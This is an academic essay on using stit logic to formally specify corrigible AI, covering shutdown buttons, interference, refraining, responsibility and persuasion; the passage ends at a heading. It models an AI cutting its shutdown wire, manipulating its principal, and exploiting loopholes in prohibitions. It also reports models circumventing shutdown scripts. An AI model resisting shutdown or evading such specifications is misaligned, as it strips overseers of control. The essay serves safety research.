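# Stit logic as a language for specifying corrigible AI behaviour

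## Corrigibility and what a specification of it must say

AI safety researchers want artificial agents to be corrigible. A corrigible system tolerates or assists correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it, and neither prevents correction nor manipulates those people. Stit logic, short for "sees to it that", is a family of formal languages for describing what agents bring about by their choices. Deontic stit logics also describe what agents ought to bring about. Corrigibility largely concerns how one agent's actions and omissions affect another agent's power to act, so stit logic seems well suited to specifying it. Whether it is depends first on what a specification of corrigibility must say. In this section, the principal, P, is the person or body entitled to correct or stop the system, A.

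### The conditions and their variants

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the notion in *Corrigibility* (2015) and set four minimum conditions. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least notify the programmers. And it must preserve their ability to correct or stop it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any agents it creates must be corrigible too.

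These conditions conflict with a default incentive. An agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function U, a numerical scoring of outcomes, can usually expect a higher U if it keeps running with U intact, so it has a reason to resist both shutdown and any change to U. Developers may have good reasons to want such changes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists three: they specified the goal wrongly (for example, by rewarding answers that users approve of, which produced a sycophant), the system generalised wrongly from its training examples, or their own preferences have changed since deployment. The agent's incentive matters little in a weak system, because developers can simply switch it off. As Soares and colleagues note, the problem arises when the agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building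 new agents without buttons.

The same paper contains a second, narrower list of requirements, for the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button. The function must give the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button, but no incentive to prevent or cause a press. It must favour building sub-agents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should maximise its ordinary goal. This list omits the first list's repair requirement and adds the condition against causing a press. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes the second list as the definition of corrigibility, so an agent could satisfy that definition while leaving a broken button unrepaired.

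In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) sets a still narrower requirement, that agents shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. He proves theorems about why such agents are hard to design. He says this "shutdownability" falls short of corrigibility, which also requires the agent to repair the button, let people modify its architecture, and keep doing so as it changes itself and creates sub-agents.

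Thorstad (2026) gives the latest restatement in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He replaces the button with a shutdown request of any form and limits the requirements to specified circumstances, which for his purposes are those in which the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe. He also removes the ban on causing requests, because he does not assume it is undesirable for an agent to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

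### May a corrigible system bring about its own shutdown?

Soares and colleagues defend the ban by considering a case where A values shutdown highly but cannot reach the button. The button exists so that P can press it when A behaves badly, so A's surest way to be shut down may be to take intentionally harmful actions that persuade P to press it.

Thornley appeals to human control of the button. In the situation he analyses, A has three options. It can leave the button alone, in which case it estimates that P will press with probability g. It can try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause one, which raises it to h. Humans have total control of the button only if A leaves it alone. Thornley describes causing a press as a challenge to their control, just as preventing one is.

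Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, with obstacles that make doing useful work first the easiest way to achieve it. Conitzer explores the same unorthodox idea in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. Goldstein and Robinson accept that such an AI may misbehave to get itself switched off, but think designers can cope. In their view, if an AI meant to draw cute animals draws disturbing ones to get shut down, it has failed safely, and designers can subject its next version to a "slow shutdown" that leaves it with too little computing power for further manipulation. They also concede that the AI might resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, and so might not be especially corrigible. Their proposal is therefore more an alternative to corrigibility than an interpretation of it.

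A definition that also places a requirement on the human gives a better argument for Thorstad's omission. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability. Part of it is vigilance, which in Nayebi's rephrasing means that P orders shutdown whenever stopping has the higher expected value, given what P has observed and heard from A. Anyone who wants P to request shutdown when P should will want A to report harms honestly, and honest reports of harm cause shutdown requests.

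Separating the ways an agent can cause a request resolves much of the disagreement. A reply to a reader under the LessWrong posting of *The shutdown problem* grants that nobody wants agents to hold the probability of shutdown constant in every situation. The demand applies to situations where that probability is the only thing the agent can influence. A truthful warning is different because it also changes what P knows and what P may do next. Threats and staged misbehaviour fall under the ban on manipulation, whichever list one adopts. The remaining dispute is about an agent merely pressing its own button, or getting it pressed by means that inform nobody. A specification must therefore distinguish a warning, a threat and a self-inflicted press, which no formula about whether a press occurs can do.

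### Five requirements

No single list covers everything, and the lists overlap. Reduced to the parts that concern P's correction of A, they come to five requirements:

1. Stop when asked: if P requests shutdown, A shuts down.
2. Do not interfere: A does not disable or block the means of stopping it, and does not manipulate or deceive P about their use.
3. Keep the principal able: whatever A does, P still has some choice that would stop or correct A.
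4. Repair: if a safeguard breaks, A mends it or reports the failure.
5. Bind successors: the other four hold for any system that A builds or turns itself into.

The first looks simplest, but it leaves open at least two questions, namely when the agent must stop and what counts as stopping. On timing, *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a definition of shutdown that lets an agent resist for a while, even by improperly influencing the decision to stop it, as long as it shuts down later. On what counts as stopping, Soares and colleagues imagine a system halfway through constructing a building. Dropping control of the heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if the system has to dismantle what it has built, parts of the system must stay active for hours or days.

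The requirement also, rightly, does not depend on whether stopping is a good idea. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) treats the button as a last resort for when all other assurances have failed, and a button that works only when A agrees with its use cannot serve that purpose. Nayebi proves that some policies meet the shutdown conditions and do net harm in expectation, while others violate them and do net good. A specification of corrigibility therefore need not contain a theory of what is good for P, which is a large part of its appeal.

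A can meet the second requirement without meeting the third. For example, it can leave the button untouched but copy itself to a server that the button does not reach. P then has a working button but can no longer stop A. The system's overriding objective in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) is to empower designated principals to guide, correct and control it, which is a much stronger version of the third requirement. The second requirement is hard to capture fully in a list of forbidden acts. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) sets out six desiderata for a corrigible agent and reports a case in which an agent that provably satisfies all six may still do some "lobbying for other reasons". The paper also divides the successor condition into a ban on building sub-agents that nobody can shut down and a requirement that A's successors have shutdown behaviour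 themselves.

The five requirements leave out the clause that A should otherwise pursue its goals competently. That clause concerns usefulness, and a system that never does anything could satisfy the rest of Thornley's list. But the clause does affect how strict the fourth and fifth requirements can be. Soares and colleagues ask how much time and effort an agent should spend to preserve its own shutdown behaviour. They reject the answer "at all costs" because an agent under that rule would waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked.

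### Stating a requirement and meeting it

A formal specification language has three parts: formulas, which are defined by a grammar; models, which are mathematical structures that represent systems or courses of events; and a rule that determines whether a given formula is true in a given model. Specifying a system means choosing a formula, and the system complies if that formula is true in the model that describes it.

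A simple example uses two basic statements, *press* and *off*. A model makes each of them true or false, so there are four models. The formula *press* → *off* ("if P presses, A is off") is false only in the model where *press* is true and *off* is false. This is about the weakest possible rendering of "stop when asked", because it is true whenever nobody presses, no matter what A has done to the button. The logic also does not settle what *off* means for a machine holding up a girder, so whoever builds the model has to decide.

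Writing such a formula is a different task from building a system that satisfies it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) separates these tasks. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states what is acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof or comparable assurance that the system meets the specification relative to that world model. *Absolutist AI* (2023), which proposes giving AI systems strict duties, says that developers must both specify the duties precisely and train the system adequately to follow them. Goldstein and Robinson describe a case where the training went wrong. Designers who wanted an AI to stack Lego blocks rewarded it for the height of the bottom of a block, and it learned to flip the block over instead.

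Soares and colleagues raise an objection that applies to any attempt to restrain an agent with a specification. They argue that if an agent still has a reason to deceive its programmers, penalising deception will lead it to search for ways of influencing their beliefs that fall outside the definition. Soares and colleagues would consider code that runs such a search dangerous even if they expected the search to fail. An agent with the wrong incentives would search for ways around a stit definition of interference too. The objection doesn't rule out using such a definition to judge a system or to say what training should aim at.

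The wording of a shutdown request can strongly affect whether a model complies. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and told them partway through that fetching the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025) circumvented the script and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models that they should comply by continuing to request the next task, they stopped resisting. At least some of the apparent defiance therefore depended on an instruction that did not specify what compliance involved. The experiment involved no significant harm, so it is weak evidence about dangerous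 cases.

### What already joins the two subjects

No known published work states the corrigibility conditions in stit logic, but several papers supply related pieces. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) states a learning agent's obligations in stit logic and translates its decision problem into a stit model, but the obligations are general rather than specific to corrigibility. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) encodes a deontic logic with a stit operator in machine-checkable form, for analysing legislation. *A Computationally Grounded Logic of 'Seeing-to-it-that'* (2022) has formulas in which one agent controls whether another agent controls something, which is similar to keeping the principal able to correct the AI. In *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, Lyon and van Berkel (2024) give a proof-search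 algorithm that decides what follows in deontic stit logics with several agents, and they cite autonomous systems as a motive. Stit formulas for the five requirements are therefore new applications of published definitions, and each needs to be checked against a case small enough to examine completely.

### The button case

A has a shutdown button, and a wire connects the button to A's power supply. At a first moment, m0, A chooses Keep, which leaves the wire intact, or Cut, which severs it. P then chooses Press or Wait. If A kept the wire, P makes this choice at a moment m1; if A cut it, P makes it at a different moment, m1′. A moment is a point at which agents make choices, and a history is one complete course of events running through such points. There are four histories:

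| History | A's choice at m0 | P's moment | P's choice | A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | Keep | m1 | Press | off |
| h2 | Keep | m1 | Wait | on |
| h3 | Cut | m1′ | Press | on |
| h4 | Cut | m1′ | Wait | on |

In stit logic, a choice is the set of histories that an agent's action leaves open, so Keep is {h1, h2} and Cut is {h3, h4}. Each history through m0 belongs to exactly one of them. At m1, P's choices are {h1} and {h2}; at m1′ they are {h3} and {h4}. P decides nothing at m0, and A decides nothing at m1 or m1′.

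The case simplifies the model that Soares and colleagues use by removing the agent's second action. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Here, when P presses at m1, the wire stops A, so A does not obey anyone on h1. A test of obedience will need a further moment at which A can comply or refuse. Testing for repair needs a wire that is already broken, and testing the successor requirement needs a second machine. The case also contains no beliefs or probabilities, and A cannot deceive P or make a press more or less likely except by what it does to the wire.

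This example shows why corrigibility is awkward to specify. On both h2 and h4, P waits and A stays on, so the formula *press* → *off* is true of both. But P could have stopped A by pressing on h2, whereas on h4 pressing would not have worked because A had cut the wire.

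## How stit logic defines seeing to it that something happens

A formula can distinguish h2 from h4 only if it describes what A did earlier and what P could have done instead. Stit logic has operators for both. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced the "sees to it that" operator in 1988 as a standard form for sentences that credit an agent with doing something. John Horty and Belnap worked out a forward-looking version in *The deliberative stit* (1995), and Belnap, Perloff and Ming Xu wrote a book-length treatment of the theory, *Facing the Future* (2001). *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (Belnap 1991) traces the idea behind the operator to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making something so or not so. Belnap thinks Brian Chellas gave the first explicit semantics, in 1969.

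The operator takes a sentence and returns a sentence, so the result can be negated and embedded in other sentences. Actions and events, as Belnap points out, have no negations. Specifying corrigibility requires both negation and embedding, since its requirements are largely about not preventing things and leaving someone else able to act. Belnap also holds that commands, obligations and claims about ability always concern an agent's doing something, so each should contain a stit sentence. On that view, "A ought to be off" is incomplete because it doesn't specify whether A, P or the power company has to bring this about.

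### Moments, histories and choices

A stit model arranges moments in a tree, in order of time. The tree branches only towards the future, so each moment has exactly one past. A history is a complete branch of the tree. The button case needs four further moments after P's decision to record the results, with n1 on h1, n2 on h2, and so on. After these moments, each history continues without branching. The statement *off* is true at n1 and at every later moment on h1, and nowhere else.

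Sentences in the model are true or false at a moment and a history together, written m/h. "A will be off" has no truth value at m0 alone, because the future is open there. It is true at m0/h1 and false at m0/h2.

At each moment, the model then gives each agent choices that partition the histories through that moment, as Keep and Cut do at m0. An agent with nothing to decide, like P at m0, has one choice containing all those histories. Belnap suggests that most people may be in this position most of the time, and that everyone is when asleep.

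Two conditions restrict the choices. The first is *no choice between undivided histories*. Two histories are undivided at a moment if they also share some later moment, and no choice at the earlier moment may include one and exclude the other. At m0, h1 and h2 are undivided because both run through m1. So although A can decide at m0 whether P will have a working button, it cannot decide then whether P will press it.

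The other condition is independence of agents: if one picks any available choice for each agent at a moment, at least one history belongs to all of them. The button case satisfies this trivially, since only one agent has a real decision at any moment. A simultaneous version gives the condition some work to do. Suppose A and P act at the same moment, and a cut takes effect before a press can:

| | P presses | P waits |
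|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the wire** | A goes off | A stays on |
| **A cuts the wire** | A stays on | A stays on |

Independence requires each of the four cells to contain at least one history. *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning* (Lorini 2013) explains this as meaning that agents can never lose choices because of the choices others make. A's simultaneous choice can make P's press useless but cannot make it unavailable. If A grabs P's hand, the modeller must either place the grab at an earlier moment or describe P's choice as *trying* to press.

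Belnap calls independence "Something Happens", but the condition is stronger than that name suggests, because it requires every combination of the agents' choices to be possible. Suppose two technicians can each take the only key to a control room. A model that gives both of them the choice "take the key" violates independence, since they can't both take it, so the choice has to be "reach for the key" instead. Independence is useful for reasoning about duties. In *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019), every agent has at least one ideal choice at each moment, and independence ensures that all the agents can make ideal choices together.

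### The Chellas stit, the deliberative stit and group choice

With the tree and the choices in place, the definitions are short. Let φ be any formula:

- □φ ("φ is settled") is true at m/h if φ is true at m on every history through m. ◇φ ("φ is possible") is true if φ is true at m on at least one of them.
- [A cstit: φ] is true at m/h if φ is true at m on every history in the choice of A's that contains h.
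- [A dstit: φ] is true at m/h if [A cstit: φ] is true there and φ is false at m on some other history through m.

Philosophers call the first stit operator the Chellas stit and the second the deliberative stit. The deliberative stit adds a negative condition, that things could have gone otherwise. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, give the two equivalences that define each operator from the other:

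[A dstit: φ] ↔ [A cstit: φ] ∧ ¬□φ

[A cstit: φ] ↔ [A dstit: φ] ∨ □φ

The second holds because anything A's choice guarantees is either settled anyway or not, and anything settled is true on all the histories in A's choice.

The two operators differ at m1′ on h3, where P presses a button that A has disconnected. A will stay on whatever P does, so [P cstit: ¬F *off*] is true, where F means "at some later moment". Under the Chellas stit, P therefore sees to it that A keeps running, even while trying to stop it, but this is false under the deliberative stit because A's staying on was already settled. This makes dstit the better operator for assigning responsibility.

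Cstit is easier to reason with, though, because an agent who sees to something in that sense also sees to all its logical consequences. This no longer holds when the negative condition is added. In Belnap's example, someone sees to it that an injured man is bandaged. This entails that there is an injured man, but the person does not see to it that there is one.

Belnap and Perloff's original operator, which Belnap calls the achievement stit, is backward-looking. It is true at a moment if some earlier choice by the agent guaranteed that φ would hold by now, and φ might not have held now had the agent chosen differently. For "now" to make sense on other branches, the model has to treat moments on different histories as alternative ways of filling the same instant. In the button case, m1 and m1′ fill the same instant, and the achievement stit is true at m1′, meaning that A *has seen to it* that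 P cannot shut it down. The deliberative stit is true one step earlier, at m0, while A is cutting. The achievement stit is useful for investigating who disabled the button, while a designer specifying what A may choose needs the deliberative stit. The achievement stit is also harder to define in general. Belnap describes a runner who covers a mile in ten minutes and could have dropped out at any point. No single earlier choice guaranteed the result, so Belnap lets a chain of choices count.

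A group's choice is the intersection of its members' choices, the set of histories that all of them leave open, and [{A, P} cstit: φ] is true if φ holds throughout that set. In the simultaneous version, suppose A keeps the wire and P presses. A's choice alone doesn't guarantee shutdown, because P might have waited, and neither does P's, because A might have cut the wire, but the two choices together do. So in this version P alone never has the power to stop A, even with the wire intact. A corrigibility specification therefore has to fix the order of moves, because P can guarantee shutdown by pressing only if A has no chance to cut at that same moment.

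### Why later shutdown needs temporal operators

The basic stit language has no operators for time, and much of the work on it, including Lyon and van Berkel's, concerns scenarios with a single moment. Treating "A will shut down" as a basic statement whose truth varies between histories is enough to state that P's press at m1 guarantees shutdown, but not to connect A's choice at m0 with the options P has at m1. The basic language cannot even express the rule against choosing between undivided histories, as *Cut-free Calculi and Relational Semantics for Temporal STIT Logics* (2019) points out.

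Temporal stit adds operators for evaluating formulas along a history. Xφ is true at m/h if φ is true at the next moment on h, Fφ if φ is true at some later moment on h, and Gφ if φ is true from now on along h. Lorini's 2013 system has operators for the future and the past, but none for the next moment. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) treats time as a sequence of steps and adds X and an operator for "until".

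X turns out to be indispensable for describing interference. The obvious formula for "A sees to it that P cannot shut it down" is

[A dstit: ¬◇[P cstit: F *off*]]

and no model makes it true at any moment. Whether something is possible at a moment does not depend on which history one considers, because ◇ already surveys them all. P's inability is therefore either settled true, in which case the negative condition of dstit fails, or settled false, in which case A's choice cannot guarantee it. Rong and Ding run into the same obstacle with legal powers. In their logic nothing an agent does can alter what anyone ought to do at that very moment, so they write an agent's power to change obligations as a power over the next moment, ◇[a]Xφ. Inserting X does the same job here.

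F's weakness is that it sets no deadline. A machine that shuts down after a century of resistance satisfies F *off*. The definition of shutdown that lets an agent resist for a while is lenient in the same way. To set a fixed deadline, Rong and Ding repeat X, so X X *off* means that A is off two steps from now.

### Cutting the wire

The corrected formula, a new application of these definitions, is

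[A dstit: X ¬◇[P cstit: F *off*]]

or in words, "A sees to it that at the next moment P has no choice that guarantees A's later shutdown". At m0 on h3 it comes out true, as follows.

1. On h3 A's choice is Cut, which is {h3, h4}. On both histories the next moment is m1′.
2. Only h3 and h4 run through m1′, and A never goes off on either, so F *off* is false at m1′ on both.
3. P's choices at m1′ are {h3}, pressing, and {h4}, waiting. By line 2 neither guarantees F *off*. So [P cstit: F *off*] is false on both histories, and ¬◇[P cstit: F *off*] is true on both.
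4. X ¬◇[P cstit: F *off*] is therefore true at m0 on h3 and on h4, which is the whole of A's choice. The Chellas part of dstit holds.
5. On h1 the next moment is m1. There P's choice to press is {h1}, and A is off at n1, so pressing guarantees F *off*. P can shut A down, and X ¬◇[P cstit: F *off*] is false at m0 on h1. The negative condition holds too.

On h1, A's choice is Keep, which is the set {h1, h2}. By line 5, this choice contains a history on which P can shut A down at the next moment, so the formula is false on h1. h2 belongs to the same choice as h1, and h4 to the same choice as h3, so the formula is also false on h2 and true on h4. The formula separates the two histories that *press* → *off* could not.

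The inner operator is cstit rather than dstit because dstit gives the wrong result when A is certain to stop whatever P chooses. A dstit formula would then count P as having lost the power to stop A, even though P had lost nothing worth protecting.

### One agent cannot guarantee another's free choice

Independence implies that one agent can guarantee that another guarantees φ only if φ is already settled. Formally, for two different agents A and B, [A cstit: [B cstit: φ]] implies □φ.

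To prove it, suppose [A cstit: [B cstit: φ]] is true at m/h, and take any history h′ through m. Let K be A's choice containing h and L be B's choice containing h′. By independence, some history h″ belongs to both K and L. Since h″ is in K, [B cstit: φ] is true at m/h″. B's choice on h″ is L, so φ is true on every history in L, including h′. Since h′ was arbitrary, φ is true on every history through m.

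The converse is immediate, so the two formulas are equivalent. Balbiani and colleagues use this to treat □φ as an abbreviation for a nested pair of Chellas stits whenever there are at least two agents. With the deliberative stit, [A dstit: [B dstit: φ]] can never be true, because it would make φ settled, while B's dstit requires that φ not be settled.

That covers simultaneous choices, but P usually acts after A. A similar argument from the definitions shows that [A cstit: X[P dstit: φ]] can never be true. Suppose it were true at m/h, and let m′ be the next moment on h. All histories through m′ are undivided at m, so they all lie in A's choice. P would then deliberatively see to φ at m′ on all these histories, so φ would be settled at m′, which P's dstit again rules out. The argument also holds when P and A are the same agent. A therefore cannot, by a single present choice, guarantee P's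 later decision to request a shutdown or its own later free decision to comply.

This result is mixed for corrigibility. The logic preserves P's freedom, since whatever P really decides is P's doing and not A's. But a clause forbidding A to see to it that P freely chooses to wait would forbid nothing, because no agent in any model does that. The formula for the cut wire captures cases where A takes P's options away. However, if A flatters, frightens or misleads P into waiting while the button still works, P's waiting does not count as A's doing under either stit operator, as long as P could have pressed the button.

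### Nameless actions and all-or-nothing guarantees

The framework may not apply to AI, because a program may not have choices at all. Belnap presents the branching tree as objective metaphysics, and he sets aside computer scientists' logics of programs partly because they concern action only in a wide sense that covers starter motors. If A is a deterministic program, its next output may already be fixed, in which case A has only one choice at each moment and deliberatively sees to nothing. However, a specification can do without the metaphysics. Rong and Ding build their models from possible sequences of states and the actions agents perform in them, which fits software well. A designer can count as available whatever outputs the specification is supposed to select from.

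A more persistent complaint is that actions in stit logic have no names. Cutting the wire, jamming the button and reprogramming the power supply are the same choice if they leave the same histories open. This is partly an advantage for a ban on interference, because nobody has to list the forbidden methods. But plain stit cannot express that someone does *the same thing* at two different moments, since the two sets of histories have nothing in common.

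This matters when we consider what P knows. Suppose there are two buttons, red and green, and A secretly connects only one of them. P can stop A by pressing whichever button is connected, so ◇[P cstit: F *off*] is true either way. P may even know that it is true, but still doesn't know which button to press. A system that shuffled the connections every night would pass a test of whether P has a choice that stops it, but P would be little better off than if the wire were cut.

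In *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, Horty and Pacuit (2017) respond by adding action types to the models and using them to define epistemic senses of agency and ability. They label choices with types such as "press red", and choices at different moments can share a label. P then has the epistemic ability to stop A only if a single type of action would stop A in every situation that P cannot tell apart from the actual one. Neither "press red" nor "press green" would do so, so the definition correctly implies that P lacks this ability.

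Researchers disagree about whether the labels are necessary. In *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018) object that Horty and Pacuit's semantics has major technical drawbacks. An alternative is to let an agent's knowledge cover its own current action, so that two situations are indistinguishable to P only if P is doing the same thing in both. Both critics have since worked on labelled models too, including in *Ability and knowledge* (Kuncová, Broersen and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes knowing that one can guarantee a result from knowing how to guarantee it. On either approach, a requirement that A preserve the principal's ability should concern what P knows how to do, because otherwise A can satisfy it while hiding the working button.

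Action types help much less with the other standing complaint, that an agent sees to an outcome only if its choice guarantees it. Suppose A's wire cutter slips once in a thousand attempts. A's choice to cut then includes a history on which the wire survives and P can still stop A. So A does not see to it that P is powerless, even on the histories where the cut succeeds. Because the models contain no probabilities, a cutter that nearly always works gets the same verdict as one that nearly always fails. With action types, a designer could forbid operating the cutter whatever the outcome, but would then need a list of forbidden methods, which was unnecessary when actions had no names.

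## Refraining from interference, and influence short of a guarantee

The formula for the cut wire is true when A disables the button. A specification needs the opposite, but "A does not disable the button" has three readings in stit logic. Let D be the part of the formula that describes P's loss of power, X ¬◇[P cstit: F *off*].

- ¬[A dstit: D]: A does not see to it that P loses the power to stop it.
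- [A dstit: ¬[A dstit: D]]: A refrains from seeing to it.
- [A dstit: ¬D]: A sees to it that P keeps that power.

Belnap credits Alan Ross Anderson with observing in 1962 that bringing about not-p implies not bringing about p, but the converse fails. Refraining from bringing about p is also stronger than not bringing it about, but in a different way.

### Refraining

Ruhr University Bochum's logic lecture notes, *Session 9*, illustrate the difference with a student who can study or slack off while it may or may not rain. Whatever she does, she does not see to it that it rains. But nobody would say that she refrains from making it rain, because she can't make it rain.

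One remedy is to add the missing ability and define refraining from φ as ¬[A dstit: φ] ∧ ◇[A dstit: φ]. The other is to treat not seeing to φ as something the agent itself sees to, which gives [A dstit: ¬[A dstit: φ]]. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) quotes a standard description of the second form, "an embedding of a non-acting within an acting".

The two definitions are equivalent. Suppose A sees to it that it does not see to φ. Then A does not see to φ, and the negative condition of the outer dstit requires some other history on which A does, so A could have seen to φ. Conversely, suppose A does not see to φ but could have. All histories within one choice agree on whether A sees to φ, so A's actual choice guarantees that it does not. Because A could have seen to φ, this was not settled in advance, so both conditions of the outer dstit are met. The Chellas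 stit cannot replace dstit here. Under cstit, anyone who does not see to φ sees to it that they don't, so the student would count as refraining from making it rain.

It also follows that refraining from refraining from φ is equivalent to seeing to φ. If A refrains from refraining from φ, then A could have refrained but does not. Refraining requires the ability to see to φ, so A has that ability, and since A does not refrain, it must be using it. Conversely, if A deliberatively sees to φ, then φ is false on some history through the moment. On that history A could see to φ but does not, so A was able to refrain and didn't. Therefore, once A can disable the button, each of its choices either disables the button or refrains from disabling it.

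### Why the requirement should be a prohibition

The same reasoning shows that an agent can refrain from doing something only if it is able to do that thing. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* notes that in traditional utilitarian deontic stit logic, an agent is able to do whatever it ought to do. Saying that A ought to refrain from disabling the button therefore implies that A is able to disable it, which is awkward for a specification.

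Suppose engineers put the wire where A cannot reach it. A can still choose between Compute and Idle, but the wire stays intact either way. A cannot refrain from disabling the button, so it cannot meet an obligation to refrain. By making the button safer, the engineers have made a compliant system non-compliant, and an AI trained to satisfy the obligation would have a reason to seek access to the wire. The requirement should therefore be a prohibition on ever making [A dstit: D] true, which a system without access to the wire satisfies automatically.

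The original button case cannot distinguish the three readings, because Keep satisfies all three and Cut satisfies none. To distinguish them, suppose A can also loosen the plug, after which vibration may or may not shake it out.

| | Does not see to D | Refrains from D | Sees to ¬D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps the wire, and could have cut it | true | true | true |
| A cuts the wire | false | false | false |
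| A loosens the plug, and could have cut the wire | true | true | false |
| A cannot reach the wire, and P can stop A | true | false | false |

The prohibition allows the case in the third row, where A loosens the plug and it falls out, because A still counts as having refrained from disabling the button. Requiring [A cstit: ¬D] would rule this case out. A system with no access to the wire would still comply, because cstit has no negative condition. But if lightning might destroy the wire whatever A does, no choice available to A meets the requirement.

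### What the agent could have prevented

Logics of responsibility have a test that catches the loosened plug. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, distinguish two forms of responsibility. An agent has seeing-to-it responsibility for an outcome if its action guaranteed the outcome. It has counterfactual responsibility if the outcome occurred and some other action of the agent's would have guaranteed its prevention:

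φ ∧ ◇[A cstit: ¬φ]

If the plug falls out, A is counterfactually responsible, because keeping the wire as it was would have guaranteed that P could still stop A. The test also covers omissions. An AI that watches a rat gnaw through the wire, when it could have driven the rat away, is counterfactually responsible for the button no longer working.

Neither form of responsibility can replace the other. Jiang and Naumov describe a prisoner who escapes execution only if a clemency board and the governor both support clemency. Similarly, suppose a shutdown signal has to pass through two AI systems in turn, and either can block it. If both block it at once, each has seen to it that the signal fails. Neither is counterfactually responsible, since neither could have got the signal through alone. Now suppose the signal has two parallel routes, one through each system. If both systems block it, neither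 has individually seen to the failure, because the other might have let the signal through. But each is counterfactually responsible, like the two factories in another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, where fish die only if both factories pollute the river.

When agents act in sequence, nobody may be responsible for a failure under either test. Sergot (2021), in *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit*, uses a case from a 1925 law article in which one person replaces a traveller's water with poison, another pricks a hole in the container, and the traveller sets out and dies. In a shutdown version, one system corrupts the shutdown code and a second later cuts the wire. P's loss of power was already settled when the second system acted, so that system neither saw to it nor could have prevented it. The first is not always counterfactually responsible either, because the second could still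 have cut the wire if the first had left the code alone. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, proposes a version of seeing-to-it responsibility for agents who act in turn, and shows that neither it nor counterfactual responsibility can be defined in terms of the other. For some outcomes, nobody is responsible in either sense. Shi closes this gap with higher-order responsibility, which is roughly responsibility for nobody being responsible in the ordinary sense.

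But counterfactual responsibility is too broad to serve as a prohibition. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light and a lorry ran into the back of his car. Under the counterfactual test, the uncle is responsible, because driving on would have avoided the collision, and the lorry driver is not, because he could not have avoided it. A ban on being counterfactually responsible for a dead button would make A responsible for every failure it could have prevented, including P's own decision to remove the button, if A could have locked P out of the cabinet. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes a narrower variant that also requires the agent to have been aware of its power to prevent the outcome, but an AI that knew it could lock the cabinet would still be responsible.

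### Persuasion and the chance of a press

Now suppose A leaves the wire alone and chooses between two messages, Report and Persuade. P then presses or waits. The chance of a press is 50% after Report and 1% after Persuade.

A has not seen to it that P waits, since one agent cannot guarantee another's free choice. If P waits, A is not counterfactually responsible either, because no choice of A's would have guaranteed that P pressed. Both conclusions would hold even if A's persuasion cut the chance of P pressing to one in a billion. An AI that talks P out of pressing also never faces a duty to stop when asked.

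Broersen (2011), in *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic*, adds probabilities to stit because real actions can fail. His example is someone who tries to open a door, thinking it unlikely that anyone is holding it shut. The formula [A xstit≥c: φ] is true if A makes a choice that, according to A's beliefs, has at least a probability c of bringing about φ at the next moment. A assigns probabilities to the simultaneous choices of every other agent and multiplies them to get the probability of each next state. The chance of success is the sum of the probabilities of the states in which φ is settled. With c = 1, the operator is equivalent to an ordinary guarantee.

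This solves the problem of the wire cutter that occasionally slips. If nature is an extra agent that "chooses" a slip with probability 0.001, then cutting the wire has a 99.9% chance of leaving P powerless. A ban on actions with more than, say, a 90% chance of leaving P powerless therefore rules out cutting the wire.

Persuasion is harder to model. In Broersen's models, the probabilities that A assigns to P's choice do not depend on A's own simultaneous choice, so A's message can affect P's choice only if P decides later. But an effect counts only if it is settled at the next moment, when P has not yet decided. The chance of success for "P waits" is therefore zero under both messages. A modeller can partly avoid this by making the effect "P is convinced", which can be settled at the next moment, and treating P's receptiveness as the simultaneous choice.

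Broersen also defines an operator for attempts, under which A attempts φ if no available choice has a higher chance of achieving φ than the one A makes, and at least one has a lower chance. Buying a lottery ticket can therefore be an attempt to win the jackpot, however poor the odds. A ban on attempts would need no numerical threshold, but an AI could evade it by choosing an option slightly less effective than the best one. If one speech would convince P 99% of the time and another 98% of the time, the AI can give the second without attempting to convince P.

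### Which baseline?

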